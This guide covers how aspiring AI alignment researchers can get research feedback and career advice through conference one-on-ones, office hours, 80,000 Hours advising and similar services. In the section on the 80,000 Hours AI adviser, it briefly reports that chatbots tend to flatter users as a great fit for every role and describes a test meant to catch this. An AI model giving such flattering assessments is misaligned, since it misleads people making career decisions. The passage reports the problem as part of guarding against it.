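# One-on-one meetings, office hours and career advising for aspiring alignment researchers

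## What a scheduled conversation can give a learner working alone

One-on-one meetings, office hours and career advising calls are scheduled conversations between people who want to do AI alignment research and somebody who knows the field. AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. It ranges from mathematical theory to experiments on trained models. One large branch, interpretability, is the search for the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour.

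A doctoral student has a supervisor who reads drafts, and a laboratory employee can ask a colleague at the next desk. An unaffiliated learner, who prepares for alignment research without a supervisor, employer or programme in the field, has papers, courses, forum posts and whatever conversations they can arrange. Many of the ways to arrange these conversations come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good.

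Kuhan and AW, two members of that movement, wrote a guide to one-on-ones for conference attendees. They favor conversation mainly because the answers can be tailored to the person, whereas a lecture or essay has to suit its whole audience. The learner can ask their own question, and the other person can point out a mistake within minutes, before the learner spends three weeks building on it. Kuhan and AW think this speed may be the most important benefit. They also argue that spending time with professionals teaches people things that nobody has expressed well online. In alignment research, these might include which approaches a team tried and quietly dropped, or whether it expects to hire next year.

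During a conversation, an adviser or contact may also offer to introduce the learner to someone else. Zac Kenton, a research scientist at DeepMind, got several introductions from 80,000 Hours, a donor-funded organisation that gives free career advice. In a testimonial on 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, he says those introductions played a big part in his internship at the research institute MILA. The testimonial shows how an introduction can help, but 80,000 Hours chose it for its own advertising, so it isn't evidence of how often introductions do.

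Kuhan and AW say that most one-on-ones are only okay and some are boring. They expect the best to have more than a hundred times the impact of the median one, but this is a guess from experience, without data. One commenter on their guide said she usually got more from two hours with four people who had something in common than from four separate half-hours, because nobody had to repeat themselves and she could see how the others related to each other. That seems right for a general question about the field, but less convincing when the learner has a draft to discuss, since three of the four people would sit through comments on work they had not read.

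Some questions don't need a conversation. *How to have high impact conversations*, a guide for the specialists to whom 80,000 Hours introduces its advisees, suggests writing down answers they give repeatedly, which 80,000 Hours offers to pass on before an introduction. A learner who has read these answers can spend the half-hour on questions they don't cover.

### Research feedback and career advice

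Learners bring questions about both research and careers to these conversations, and often mix the two. Research feedback is a judgement on a question, method, result or draft the learner has produced. Career advice helps the learner choose among roles, training and next steps, given their circumstances. In practice, the two differ in how much the other person has to know, and about what.

Giving research feedback requires seeing the work and being competent in its subfield. When Riggs (2024) offered free calls on interpretability projects in *Book a Time to Chat about Interp Research*, he asked people to first send a short description or a link to their paper. He welcomed anyone in interpretability but warned that he would probably help most with sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts meant to be understandable to people. He offered to review a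 paper or code, talk through conceptual problems, suggest next steps or discuss how to present results. His credentials were early work on sparse autoencoders and a later paper, which he joined because its lead found him useful to talk to.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda held similar calls with teams in an interpretability sprint at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published the recording of one, about memorisation in the small language model GPT-2 Small. In *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, he rates detailed feedback from a more experienced researcher among the best ways to improve at research, but he had no idea whether listening to someone else's feedback would be comparably useful. His doubt is reasonable, because comments on one team's experiment concern that team's data and controls, and a listener with a different project has to work out which comments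 also apply to their own.

Career advice draws on different knowledge. The adviser has to learn about the person's skills, obligations, money and appetite for risk, and must already know which roles exist, who is hiring and what training leads to those roles. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 advertisement for new advisers, describes the job as working out during the call what someone's comparative advantage is, whether they have a realistic picture of the problem they want to work on, and which introduction or objection is most likely to change what they do next. It adds that this is "often with people who know their field better than you do". An adviser can therefore be good at the job without being able to referee the advisee's research.

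The advisers' backgrounds support the same conclusion. Of the four whom 80,000 Hours presents to applicants, one was an equity analyst who had studied science and technology in fiction at Oxford, one trained in law, and one advised management consultants on changing careers. The fourth, Sudhanshu Kasewa, has a degree in machine learning and has worked as a research engineer, so his background is the closest to what a question about an experiment requires. 80,000 Hours does want every adviser to know at least one area well enough for a specialist to take them seriously, but that area may be AI policy or biosecurity, neither of which helps much in judging an experiment on a language model.

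In a hypothetical example, a software engineer has spent four months of evenings working on a small language model. She thinks she has found a component that tracks whether a sentence is in the past tense, because the model gets verb endings wrong when she switches the component off. She has two questions.

A competent reviewer could answer "Does this experiment support my claim?" without knowing the learner's savings, age or country. The reviewer would ask what else went wrong when she switched off the component she thinks handles tense. If the model also made mistakes with plurals and punctuation, the component may serve grammar in general rather than tense in particular. The reviewer would also ask whether switching off a random component of the same size does as much damage, and whether she ran the test on fresh sentences or on the ones in which she first noticed the pattern.

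If she asks "Should I leave my job to do more of this?", an adviser would want to know how many months she could live without a salary, who else depends on her income, whether her visa is tied to her employer, and whether she could keep the job at three days a week. The adviser would also need to know which organisations take people with her background and what they ask to see. Her experiment on tense is fairly weak evidence of her prospects, because a sound result does not show that anyone will pay her to produce more, and a flawed one might even count in her favour if she found and fixed the flaw herself.

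A learner can mistake feedback on her experiment for career advice, or the reverse. A researcher who likes the experiment and tells her she ought to do this work full time is answering a career question with the knowledge needed to judge an experiment. Likewise, an adviser can be enthusiastic about her plans without having checked her experiment's controls. Some people can answer both questions, such as a researcher who also hires for a team, but even then she would do better to ask them separately.

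A few conversations serve neither purpose. Carson Jones, who had spent four years in operations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, offered alignment researchers free hour-long calls about how to become more effective. He said that he was not a researcher and had no ready-made solutions, and that he would mostly ask questions until people arrived at their own plan. That kind of help requires little knowledge of the subfield or the job market. It suits a learner who is stuck or avoiding the work, but not one who needs to find out whether a result holds.

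### The three routes

A one-on-one is a scheduled private conversation between two people, and at a conference it usually lasts about half an hour. The conferences that matter most here are EA Global and EAGx. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, the Centre organises EA Global, while community members organise EAGx events with its support, mainly for people from the region. Both run for two or three days and draw from several hundred to over a thousand people. Accepted applicants use an app called Swapcard to choose a person to meet, a time and a place. That person may be a senior researcher, somebody who is hiring, or another learner with the same doubts.

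Office hours are time a researcher sets aside in advance for people who book or turn up. The host decides who may come and what to talk about, and the offer lasts as long as the host has spare time. Riggs offered his in December 2024 because he had burnt out on coding but could still talk about research for eight hours a day. He wanted to give away at least 20 hours of his time that month.

In a career advising call, an adviser helps someone choose and enter a line of work. Advisers vary widely in how much practice they have had. An adviser at 80,000 Hours holds 10 to 12 of these calls a week as a full-time job. At AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation, the advisers are peers. *Peer Advisor at AI Safety Quest*, a notice for volunteers, describes 30-minute "Navigation Calls" for newcomers, with each adviser taking one to four a week. The organisation asks these volunteers to commit at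 least three hours a week for six months and to provide coaching and context on the field.

| | Conference one-on-one | Office hours | Career advising call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is on the other side** | Another attendee: researcher, employer or fellow learner | A researcher, usually with a narrow specialism | A professional or volunteer adviser |
| **How one gets in** | Apply to the conference, then request a meeting in the event app | Book through the host's calendar link or turn up, often after sending a note or draft | Apply or book with the service; some services select |
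| **Usual length** | About 30 minutes | 15 to 60 minutes | About 30 to 45 minutes |
| **Cost to the learner** | EA Global: usually $500, with reduced and free tickets for those who need them. EAGx: prices vary, most events have a free option. Travel is extra | Free | Free |
| **Original purpose** | Connections and exchange of ideas among attendees | Whatever the host chooses; often research feedback | Career advice |

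The last row is only a starting point. A conference meeting can serve either purpose, depending on whom the learner asks, and a career call can end with an introduction to someone who can read the draft. Time matters as well as cost. A conference takes a weekend and perhaps a flight, which is a lot for one conversation but reasonable for fifteen.

### The AISafety.com directory

*14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* (Robertson and Elverlin, January 2025) announced a directory of advisors who offer calls. The directory is on AISafety.com, a website that gathers resources for people entering AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment research. Bryce Robertson owed his own job largely to a call with 80,000 Hours, and he thought many people who wanted to work on AI safety did not know such calls existed. The directory was also meant as a link that people already in the field could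 send to newcomers.

Members of the AI safety community can offer calls by setting up a scheduling page and registering through a form. Learners can review an adviser afterwards, and the site's staff use the reviews to adjust which advisers they list and how they rank them. The announcement mentions no test of competence for advisers, so a listing is good evidence that someone is willing to talk but much weaker evidence that the call will help.

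By 16 March 2026 the directory, *Advisors*, had grown to 22 entries in one version and 24 in another of the same date. All the calls are free. Each entry has a short description and a "status" label, and nearly all have a "focus" label.

The directory labels each entry's focus as "Career/contribution" or "Other", and 18 of the 22 entries in the shorter version have the first label. Research feedback comes under "Other", where one person, who goes by the name Gurkenglas, offers advice on mathematics, coding and alignment research. The same label covers a specialist in grants and budgeting, a legal and policy adviser and a trained counsellor. Effective Thesis, under the career label, offers some of this feedback by helping students strengthen the case that their research will matter. Apart from these exceptions, the directory lists career advisers, so the software engineer with the tense experiment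 would find plenty of help with her second question but very little with her first.

The career services' descriptions show who each one is for more clearly than their labels do. Successif, High Impact Professionals and Impact Academy all want experienced professionals. Other services are for consultants, people who want a government job in the United Kingdom, or mid-career and senior people in Germany. Magnify Mentoring pairs people from underrepresented backgrounds with a mentor for a series of meetings, and Søren Elverlin, who co-wrote the announcement, invites people with unusual backgrounds or skills. A beginner who fits none of these groups has a rather short list of options. AI Safety Quest and Probably Good, a general career service, are the obvious places to start. 80,000 Hours is also an option, though it turns some applicants away.

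The status label, "Active" or "Inactive", matters because old invitations stay online after a service has stopped. Arkose, a nonprofit for people with machine learning expertise, invited professors, doctoral students and engineers to request calls of 30 to 45 minutes. Its post still reads as an open offer, but the directory marks Arkose inactive, along with two services for people who wanted to start organisations. When Probably Good reopened its advising after a break, a commenter from AISafety.com replied that he had updated its status. Someone has to update each label by hand, so a learner should still check the adviser's own booking page before preparing for a call. Under the same post, a reader asked whether to approach Probably Good, 80,000 Hours or both, and the answer was to apply to both.

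## Applying for career advising and what happens on the call

80,000 Hours has published its selection criteria, an outline of its calls and several years of figures, so learners can find out fairly precisely what they are applying for. Applicants first fill in a form, and most don't get past this stage. The rest write preparation notes, talk to an adviser by video and, in some cases, stay in touch afterwards.

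### The application

The application form takes about ten minutes. Huon Porteous, who runs the advising team, explained in an online discussion, *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, that it has only two substantive questions: which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing, and which careers they are considering. 80,000 Hours is happy with a couple of paragraphs of current thinking, including uncertainties, and suggests that a call early in the planning might be better than one later.

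The software engineer with the tense experiment could write that she has spent four months of evenings on interpretability, that she has a result nobody has checked yet, and that she is choosing between a three-day week at her current job, a full-time training programme and another year of saving. A reviewer could then see what an adviser would help her decide, which would be unclear if she wrote only that she cares about AI safety and wants guidance.

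80,000 Hours looks for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically, and already know the basic ideas in its career guide. It also wants them to be interested in the problems it ranks as most pressing, especially risks from AI, and able to do well in a demanding career. On its application page *Talk through what's happening in AI*, it says it currently focuses on people who could make a big difference soon, which often means at least five years of work experience. Its general application page doesn't include this statement. 80,000 Hours tells students on both pages that they may apply, but a student three years from a first job is competing with engineers who could change jobs within months.

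In *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising*, 80,000 Hours reports that it is much more likely to accept people who explore the material it recommends, which includes its own articles, forecasts such as *AI 2027*, and books such as Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. The reading may not be the cause, since somebody who chooses to read three books about AI risk probably had clearer questions and a stronger interest to begin with. Aspiring alignment researchers have often read several of these works already. The application form includes a list of resources where applicants can mark what they have read, and filling it in properly takes little effort.

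An automated system handles the initial review. Staff developed its criteria from more than 20,000 manually reviewed applications and more than 6,000 advising calls. When staff are highly confident that the system's decision matches what a colleague would have decided, that decision may stand without human review. In many cases a staff member also reviews the application, and applicants can email to ask for a second review.

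The staff also check periodically that the system's assessments still match their own. It is much harder to check whether the staff choose the right people, because nobody finds out what a call would have done for an applicant who never had one. It helps applicants to be explicit, because reviewers have only the form to go on. A friend who reads "I've been playing around with GPT-2" may know that the writer has run controlled experiments since March, but a reviewer can't tell that from the sentence.

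Applicants usually hear back in two to three weeks. Anyone with an urgent decision can put it in the application and email the team.

### The 2025 shift towards AGI

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It did so mainly because it thought that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, that fairly little work was being done on the risks, and that people could still influence the laws and norms for the technology. It had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in them, so the decision changed advising less than it changed the podcast, which used to cover many topics.

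The decision did affect whom the advisers accept. Porteous wrote that the advisers still planned to talk to people considering any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but that applicants not mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar. This helps people already studying alignment, because they now compete with fewer people from other fields for calls.

In its May 2026 advertisement for advisers, 80,000 Hours described the people they talk to as largely working on AI safety, with a smaller share in biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas. Another participant in the same discussion therefore put it too strongly in claiming that "all roads here lead to AI" and wanting group organisers to warn people that they would hear only about careers in AI. But 80,000 Hours also announced that it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, so its advice on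 those careers is likely to go out of date. A learner torn between alignment and global health should talk to a second service as well. 80,000 Hours pointed to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as organisations that cover some of the areas it was leaving.

In a public question-and-answer session in 2023, before the shift, 80,000 Hours' advisers said they were certainly more likely to point people towards causes like AI safety than away from them. But they would explore other options with somebody who was burnt out, and they discussed further study, more time in industry, or a different problem with people who had applied widely to AI safety organisations without much success.

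One person in that session had applied to more than five fellowships, all with many times more applicants than places, and asked what to do. The advisers agreed that the field had too few mentors and that this made it less valuable for one more person to try to enter technical AI safety. They still thought trying was often a good move for people with the right fit, but recommended going through academia or software engineering before fellowships run by effective altruists. One added that machine learning skills are still useful in other jobs if the attempt fails. This advice is three years old, and the mentor shortage and the software engineering job market may both have changed, so a learner in the same position could ask an adviser whether it still holds.

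### How many applicants get a call

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours published the number of applications and calls for each year since 2020. The last row of the table is the ratio of the two.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| **Calls** | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| **Calls per 100 applications** | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

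Applications grew about tenfold in four years, and calls less than fivefold. The last row compares calls with applications, so it can differ from the acceptance rate. Some calls are second conversations with earlier advisees, some accepted applicants never book, and people who apply in December may have their call in January. For example, if advisers accept 16 out of 100 applications, three of the 16 never book and one former advisee comes back, the table shows 14.

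These complications are probably too small to explain a fall from 38 to 14, so the average application has become much less likely to lead to a call. A well-prepared alignment learner's chances may not have fallen as far. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, and later concluded that the advertisements were not attracting promising people as cheaply as it wanted. Some of the extra applications may have come from people with only a passing interest.

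By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had raised its bar for applications, which it said cut the number of calls by about 20%. It had also begun approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon and offering them calls. It still expected to hold around 1,400 calls in 2025. According to its *Half-year update* for the end of that year, four advisers were aiming for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of 1,200 a year. In July 2026, the organisation's list of *Organisational reviews* had no newer update giving the actual number.

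80,000 Hours says staffing is the main limit on its growth. In 2023 its advisers each held about 400 calls and spent about two and a quarter hours on each advisee, including preparation, research, introductions and emails. At that rate, talking to everyone who applied in 2024 would take about 24 full-time advisers. In May 2026 the organisation was trying to hire up to three more advisers, which would still leave most applicants without a call.

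### What a rejection means

80,000 Hours gives several reasons for turning people away that have little to do with ability. Sometimes an adviser can help only if they know of a suitable role or contact at the time. First-year students may gain more from the free career guide than from half an hour with an adviser. The reviewers also admit they make mistakes, because they work from a short form. 80,000 Hours rejected Porteous when he applied while organising a university group.

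In a comment under 80,000 Hours' description of its calls, a teacher in higher education who had just been rejected asked whether this meant they were a lost cause or seemed not to need advice. It could have been either, so a rejection is poor evidence about the applicant.

An invented example shows roughly how much being turned down for a call should change an applicant's view of their own prospects. Suppose that 100 people apply, 25 of them would make good alignment researchers, and 14 get a call. Reviewers pick seven of the 25 promising applicants and seven of the other 75, so a promising applicant is three times as likely to get a call as anyone else. Of the 86 people without a call, 18 are promising, or 21%. An applicant who put their own prospects at 25% before applying should now put them at 21%. If all 14 calls went to promising people, 11 of the remaining 86 would still be promising,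 or 13%, but that would require reviewers who never give a call to an unpromising applicant.

A rejection does show that the form gave reviewers no strong reason to choose this person from a pool that grew by almost 800 applications a month in 2024. 80,000 Hours welcomes new applications, particularly from people whose situation has changed, and doesn't mind a second attempt after six months. Sending the same two paragraphs again would probably lead to another rejection, but by then the engineer may have had a researcher check her result, or her employer may have agreed to a shorter week.

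Rejection can be discouraging even when it carries little information. Porteous wrote that some of his own rejections took all the momentum out of his job searches and, he suspects, slowed his career substantially. He still thinks that people interested in the organisation's top problems should spend the ten minutes applying, provided a rejection wouldn't worry them too much, because the two questions are worth answering anyway. That seems right for most learners, though someone who has had four rejections this month might reasonably wait.

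### Preparing for the call

Accepted applicants get a booking link and a preparation document with questions about how they define a positive impact, which problems they want to work on and which careers appeal to them. 80,000 Hours says advisees have consistently called filling it in one of the most valuable parts of the service. It takes about an hour, and anyone can copy the document and complete it alone. Rejected applicants can therefore still get much of the benefit, especially if a friend reads and challenges their answers.

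The adviser reads the document only briefly. Porteous describes a typical day as about an hour of preparation, three hours of calls and an hour of following up with earlier advisees, which leaves around 20 minutes of preparation for each hour of conversation. So the facts that limit the learner's choices, such as a visa, a mortgage or a deadline for answering an offer, belong near the top.

Advisees choose their own adviser when they book. 80,000 Hours says that any of its advisers can discuss any career, and recommends taking whoever is free. An engineer may want to wait a few days for Sudhanshu Kasewa, a former research engineer, because he is more likely to know what a research team expects of a new engineer. He has also contributed to the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field. A learner who wants to start an organisation might prefer Jack Rafferty, who founded and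 ran LEEP, a charity that works against lead poisoning.

80,000 Hours also advises people not to wait until they feel ready to have their call, since the adviser can help make the plan and mistakes are easier to correct early. One commenter had put off applying for months because they didn't feel ready, then applied the same night a friend mentioned that accepted applicants receive preparation materials.

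### On the call and afterwards

The adviser usually begins a call with someone early in their career by discussing their present situation and where it will lead if they change nothing. The adviser then asks them to set aside their own skills and think about what the world needs, which problems they would choose and why. Next, they discuss which of those problems the person could help with, which careers would lead there, and how to test whether a career suits them. If a decision is due soon, they compare the options. Towards the end, they settle what the person will do in the next week, month, six months and year, and write down when.

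If someone has already chosen a problem, the adviser may ask for their theory of change, an account of how their work would lead to the result they want. An engineer studying which part of a model handles the past tense might have to explain how knowing this would make any AI system safer. She could answer that she is practising on an easy case, and that the same methods might one day reveal whether a model is concealing something. The adviser can then ask how she plans to get from the easy case to the hard one, and whether another project would teach her the same methods faster. They can discuss these questions without checking whether her experiment works.

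Advisers cannot hire anyone, and they don't usually edit CVs or cover letters or hold practice interviews. 80,000 Hours says that other services offer this kind of help and that it would rather help people choose what to work on than help one applicant beat another to the same job.

After the call, the adviser may introduce the learner to employers, funders or possible collaborators. 80,000 Hours reports more than 1,500 introductions in the previous year. With 1,200 to 1,400 calls a year, that would average about one per call, though some advisees may get none. Advisees can also join a Slack group for former advisees and let the team recommend them for jobs. The May 2026 advertisement mentions small grants to remove obstacles to a career move, and the team has already made some, so a learner held back by a modest sum could say so.

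Small questions that come up after the call can go to the adviser by email. A second call makes more sense when the person's situation has changed. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of someone who no longer believes in the problem they chose, someone who has explored several options and can't decide between the last few, and someone about to finish a course they began after the first call. It doesn't guarantee a second call and often speaks to people only once. The engineer would have a good case for one if she had spent three months on a shorter week and now had to choose between a doctoral place and a job offer, but a poor case if she hadn't yet done what she agreed to do on the first call.

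Most advisees rate their calls highly and many report changing their plans, but these reports don't establish how much of that change the call caused.

### The AI adviser

People who don't want to wait, or whom 80,000 Hours has rejected, can use its AI adviser without applying. It began as AdvisorBot, a trial version the advising team released in late 2025 to help people prepare for calls and look for jobs. *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison et al., 2026) presented it in September 2026 as free career advising for everyone. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable model without further training. Its builders give it instructions and background on career advice, and connect it to the 80,000 Hours job board. It can store information about a user between conversations and send emails about deadlines. It has no special system for fetching 80,000 Hours' articles, because that material was already in the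 model's original training data, but it is instructed to search when details or recent events matter.

A learner could use Claude directly, and Addison admits it is a high bar to compete against. He thinks his team's biggest advantage is its work on honestly assessing whether someone suits a role. Chatbots easily fall into telling people they are a great fit for everything, so the team built a test around what it calls the rationally pessimistic user. The test presents the adviser with people who correctly suspect that a job is too big a stretch for now, and checks that the reply contains no meaningless encouragement.

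This is a sensible test of a common failure, but the people in it already have doubts, and their doubts are correct. Success on the test is weak evidence of what a learner would hear if she wrongly believed either that four months of evening study had made her ready for a research post or that she had no chance. A learner can make up for some of this by asking for the strongest reasons a hiring manager would reject her and checking them against real job advertisements.

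Addison has seen the adviser write things the team did not want, including statements with the wrong degree of confidence. He calls it experimental, says its quality is hard to control, and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. Users rated it 6.0 out of 7 on average across 911 responses, but the rating request appears after its fourth message, long before they can know whether the advice was good. Administrators may review conversations, so they may not be private.

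Users can choose to add what they tell the adviser to a database that 80,000 Hours uses to help employers find candidates, sometimes for unadvertised jobs. Opting in is worthwhile, but it isn't a reliable way to find a job. Between 2023 and mid-2025, the organisation carried out 491 searches and learnt of 24 people the searches had helped to place. 80,000 Hours wrote in August 2026 that roughly half the people hired for roles it searched for had never been in the database.

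The AI adviser suits the early work of listing options, finding programmes and drafting answers to the preparation questions. A human adviser may have recently heard unpublished news that the AI adviser lacks, such as that a particular team lead plans to hire in January and would like to see an interpretability project. One commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement suggested using the information the AI adviser collects about people to decide who should get the human advisers' time. This would give reviewers far more information than a ten-minute form.

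### Other advising services

The other services differ mostly in whom they are for. The last column gives their position in AISafety.com's directory in March 2026.

| | **Audience** | **Subject** | **Selection** | **Status** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Quest** | Newcomers at various levels of experience | AI safety | Open to newcomers | Active |
| **Probably Good** | All career stages | Many causes | By application | Active |
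| **Successif** | Experienced professionals | Technical AI risk, AI governance and policy | By experience | Active |
| **Arkose** | Mid-career people with machine learning expertise | Technical AI safety | By expertise | Inactive |

AI Safety Quest is the easiest to approach. In *Peer Advisor at AI Safety Quest*, the organisation asks its volunteers for empathy, enthusiasm for learning and the ability to connect people, and trains them for the calls. In a 30-minute call, they can explain how the field fits together and suggest a first course or local group. They are less likely to know a hiring manager or to notice that a senior engineer is aiming too low. A learner who has read for a month and feels lost will probably get more from this call than an engineer choosing between two offers.

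Probably Good takes people with specific plans and people who have barely started. When it reopened its advising, a group organiser at the University of Chicago asked whether it could handle about 13 participants a quarter from one introductory course. Probably Good said yes, for the time being, and encouraged all of them to apply. 80,000 Hours could hardly make the same offer, with 14 calls per 100 applications. Probably Good warned that its capacity would depend on demand, so it may accept a smaller share of applicants now. It drew on advice from 80,000 Hours in designing the service but covers a wider range of causes, so it is the better second opinion for someone not yet sure about AI.

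Successif suits a lawyer or security engineer with twelve years' experience who wants to move into work on AI risk, but not a recent graduate.

Arkose was the service closest to research, but it has closed. Its founder, Vael, promised callers a list of safety papers in their own area, introductions to possible mentors and collaborators, and support for six months after the call in *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*. Arkose had a team of three, two of them in operations. It held calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, then announced that it was shutting down for lack of funding. One commenter on the announcement knew of no other organisation that did the same job. Successif offers some of the same help to people well into a career, but a doctoral student in machine learning who wants to know which safety papers bear on their thesis would now do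 better to ask a researcher who works on the subject.

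## Arranging one-on-one meetings at a conference

A learner who needs to talk to researchers rather than a career adviser can meet several in one weekend at EA Global or an EAGx event. Most of the work comes before the conference, when the learner has to get admitted, pay for the trip and persuade busy people to meet for half an hour.

### Who gets in

EA Global scheduled three conferences for 2026, in San Francisco (13–15 February), London (29–31 May) and New York City (16–18 October). One application covered all three, according to the 2026 announcement. The next two are in San Francisco on 19–21 March 2027 and London on 28–30 May 2027.

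EA Global's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* describes the conference's intended attendees as people who understand effective altruism well and act on it, many of them already in related jobs. Regional EAGx events are for people who know the core ideas and want to learn how to apply them. EA Summits, which last one day, are for people mostly new to the ideas. *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026) reports that the organisers planned 10 EAGx events and at least 22 summits for 2026. Attendees of EA Global and EAGx must be at least 18.

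A learner with a draft will probably find more people able to judge it at EA Global, and more people in their own position at an EAGx. James Herbert, who led the team behind EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025, reports that 53% of its 517 attendees were at their first EAGx. Some of them may have been experienced researchers, but a beginner there would still have been among many other newcomers.

*EA Global admissions bar* explains how staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism choose attendees. They look mainly for an understanding of effective altruism and for signs that the applicant can make progress on a useful career path, or help others do so. They approved 84% of 3,460 applications in 2024, up from 76% in 2023, and think the rise came partly from requiring less familiarity with effective altruism from experienced professionals. 80,000 Hours is far more selective about whom it advises, so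 someone it turned down has a fair chance of getting into a conference.

The staff consider an application weak if, for example, the applicant writes only that they plan to start an AI safety organisation, with no details or relevant experience, or mainly wants to meet like-minded people. Being unsure of one's plans doesn't hurt an application if the reasoning is clear. The engineer with the tense experiment could describe her project and her choices as she would to 80,000 Hours. She should also explain why she thinks risks from AI deserve her time, because knowing some interpretability doesn't show that she understands effective altruism.

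Applicants can answer the questions on the form in bullet points. One applicant had been spending three or more hours on it, which shocked another commenter because it has three short questions. Rejected applicants can apply again once applications for the next conference have closed, and the admission standard stays the same.

Several commenters asked why the Centre doesn't admit everyone, given that it already accepts most applicants and suspects its reputation for selectiveness puts good ones off. The staff answered that open admission would attract many more people who don't fit, that chance conversations would get worse, and that senior professionals might stop coming. Their answer is a guess about people who have never applied, but learners have reason to care about the last point, because senior professionals are the people they most want to meet.

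The staff don't favour any cause or set a target for how many attendees work on AI safety, so a learner can't assume that a particular conference will have five interpretability researchers.

### What attending costs

Students and job seekers can ask for a free EA Global ticket on the application form. Even the full price of $500 is subsidized, since the Centre spent about $1,600 per attendee in 2024. The Centre tells applicants not to skip the conference to save it money. EAGxAmsterdam tickets cost about €120.

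Travel and a hotel can easily cost more than the ticket. EA Global's *Travel Support* says travel funds are for people who earn less than $50,000 a year, with exceptions for those who have dependants or very precarious work. Reviewers decide on admission before they can see the travel request, so asking for support can't hurt an application. But the money is limited, and the organisers warn people not to make plans that depend on it. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their EA Global tickets because they couldn't afford to attend, about 30% of all cancellations.

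EAGx events set their own limits on travel support. EAGxIndia caps most support for international travel at £750, according to an undated policy. In 2024, EAGxBerkeley paid at most $400, normally for no more than three nights, and gave priority to people in the western United States. Other events may offer more or nothing, so learners should check the policy for the one they want to attend.

Suppose the engineer earns too much to qualify for travel support. She pays $500 for the ticket, $350 for a flight and $300 for two nights in a hotel, for a total of $1,150. If she has 12 meetings, each costs her about $96. If only three help, each useful one costs about $383. That may be a fair price for finding out that four months of work rest on a bad control, but she should first try to get the same answer by email or video call. Kuhan and AW write in their guide to one-on-ones that most people they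 know in the community are happy to talk outside conferences.

The published application deadlines leave little time to arrange travel. In the *EA Global* listing for San Francisco, applications closed on 1 February and answers were due by 4 February, nine days before the start. The deadline for London was 10 May, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* listing, and the deadline for New York was 27 September, according to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. Both were 19 days before the start. Anyone who needs a visa or a cheap flight would do better to apply much earlier. The organisers write visa letters for people they have admitted, but don't advise on the visa process.

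Attendees get access to Swapcard, the conference app, only one to two weeks before the event. If the event offers refunds, the deadline is a few weeks beforehand, so a learner may have to commit to the trip before seeing who is coming. It helps to check the speaker list, if there is one, and to ask two or three researchers in the relevant subfield whether they plan to go.

### Profiles and requests

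A Swapcard profile has room for what a person does, what they want to discuss and what they can offer others. "Interested in AI safety" describes a large share of the attendees, so the engineer could write instead that she wants criticism of the controls in an interpretability experiment on a small language model. She could also offer to explain how software teams test their code or help another beginner set up a first experiment. An interpretability researcher who searches the attendee list might then contact her.

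Attendees can filter the app's attendee list by interest and career stage. *5-Minute Advice for EA Global*, a short checklist by a conference attendee, recommends sending a one-line message to the first 20 suitable people, or to the last 20, because the app lists people alphabetically. It allows ten minutes for 20 copied messages and an hour for 20 written after reading each profile. The extra time is worthwhile when the meeting is about research, because the other person needs to know whether they can help.

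A weak request might read:

> Hi! I'm getting into AI safety and your work looks really interesting. Would you be up for a chat sometime this weekend?

The recipient can't tell whether the sender wants a job, an explanation of a paper or comments on an experiment. They also have to write back to find a time. A stronger request to the same person would be:

> Hi Priya, I'm a software engineer testing how a small language model handles the past tense. When I switch off one component, verb endings go wrong, but so do some plurals. Which control would you run next? I can send you one page with two plots beforehand. I've suggested Saturday at 14:30 by the meeting tables, but it's fine to decline or move it.

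This gives Priya a question she can answer in half an hour, and she can see at once whether someone else would answer it better. The checklist also recommends proposing a time in the first or second message and inviting the other person to change it.

Some people never reply to meeting requests. Charlotte Darnell works on the Centre's community health team, which hears complaints about how attendees treat each other. In *Avoiding some 1:1 pitfalls at EA Global/x*, Darnell (2025) quotes an attendee who had at least a dozen requests that nobody accepted or declined. Another attendee's comment explains that an unanswered request blocks the time in the sender's calendar, so nobody else can book it. Learners should therefore answer the requests they receive. If their own request goes unanswered, they should send a reminder, then withdraw it after another day or two of silence. Kuhan and AW say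 that people often miss messages and appreciate a reminder, so silence is poor evidence that someone didn't want to meet.

Darnell asks people who need to cancel a meeting to do so as early as they can. Even an hour's notice lets the other person eat, rest or meet someone else. She suggests that anyone running more than five minutes late send a message.

### A plan for 12 half-hours

EA Global London 2025 had 1,596 attendees, and *A reflection on EA Global London* (Harling, 2025) says that more than 10,000 meetings likely took place over the weekend. If each meeting involved two attendees, 10,000 meetings would average about 12.5 per person. This average relies on the organisers' rough estimate, and individual totals may have varied widely, with perhaps 25 meetings for a well-known researcher and three for a shy newcomer.

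Twelve half-hour meetings, or six hours in total, is therefore a normal amount. The engineer could divide them as in this invented plan. The last column shows what happens if the people she most wants to meet are harder to book.

| | Meetings | Requests if half accept | Requests if acceptance differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People who can judge the tense experiment** | 5 | 10 | 15 (one in three accepts) |
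| **People one or two career steps ahead** | 4 | 8 | 6 (two in three accept) |
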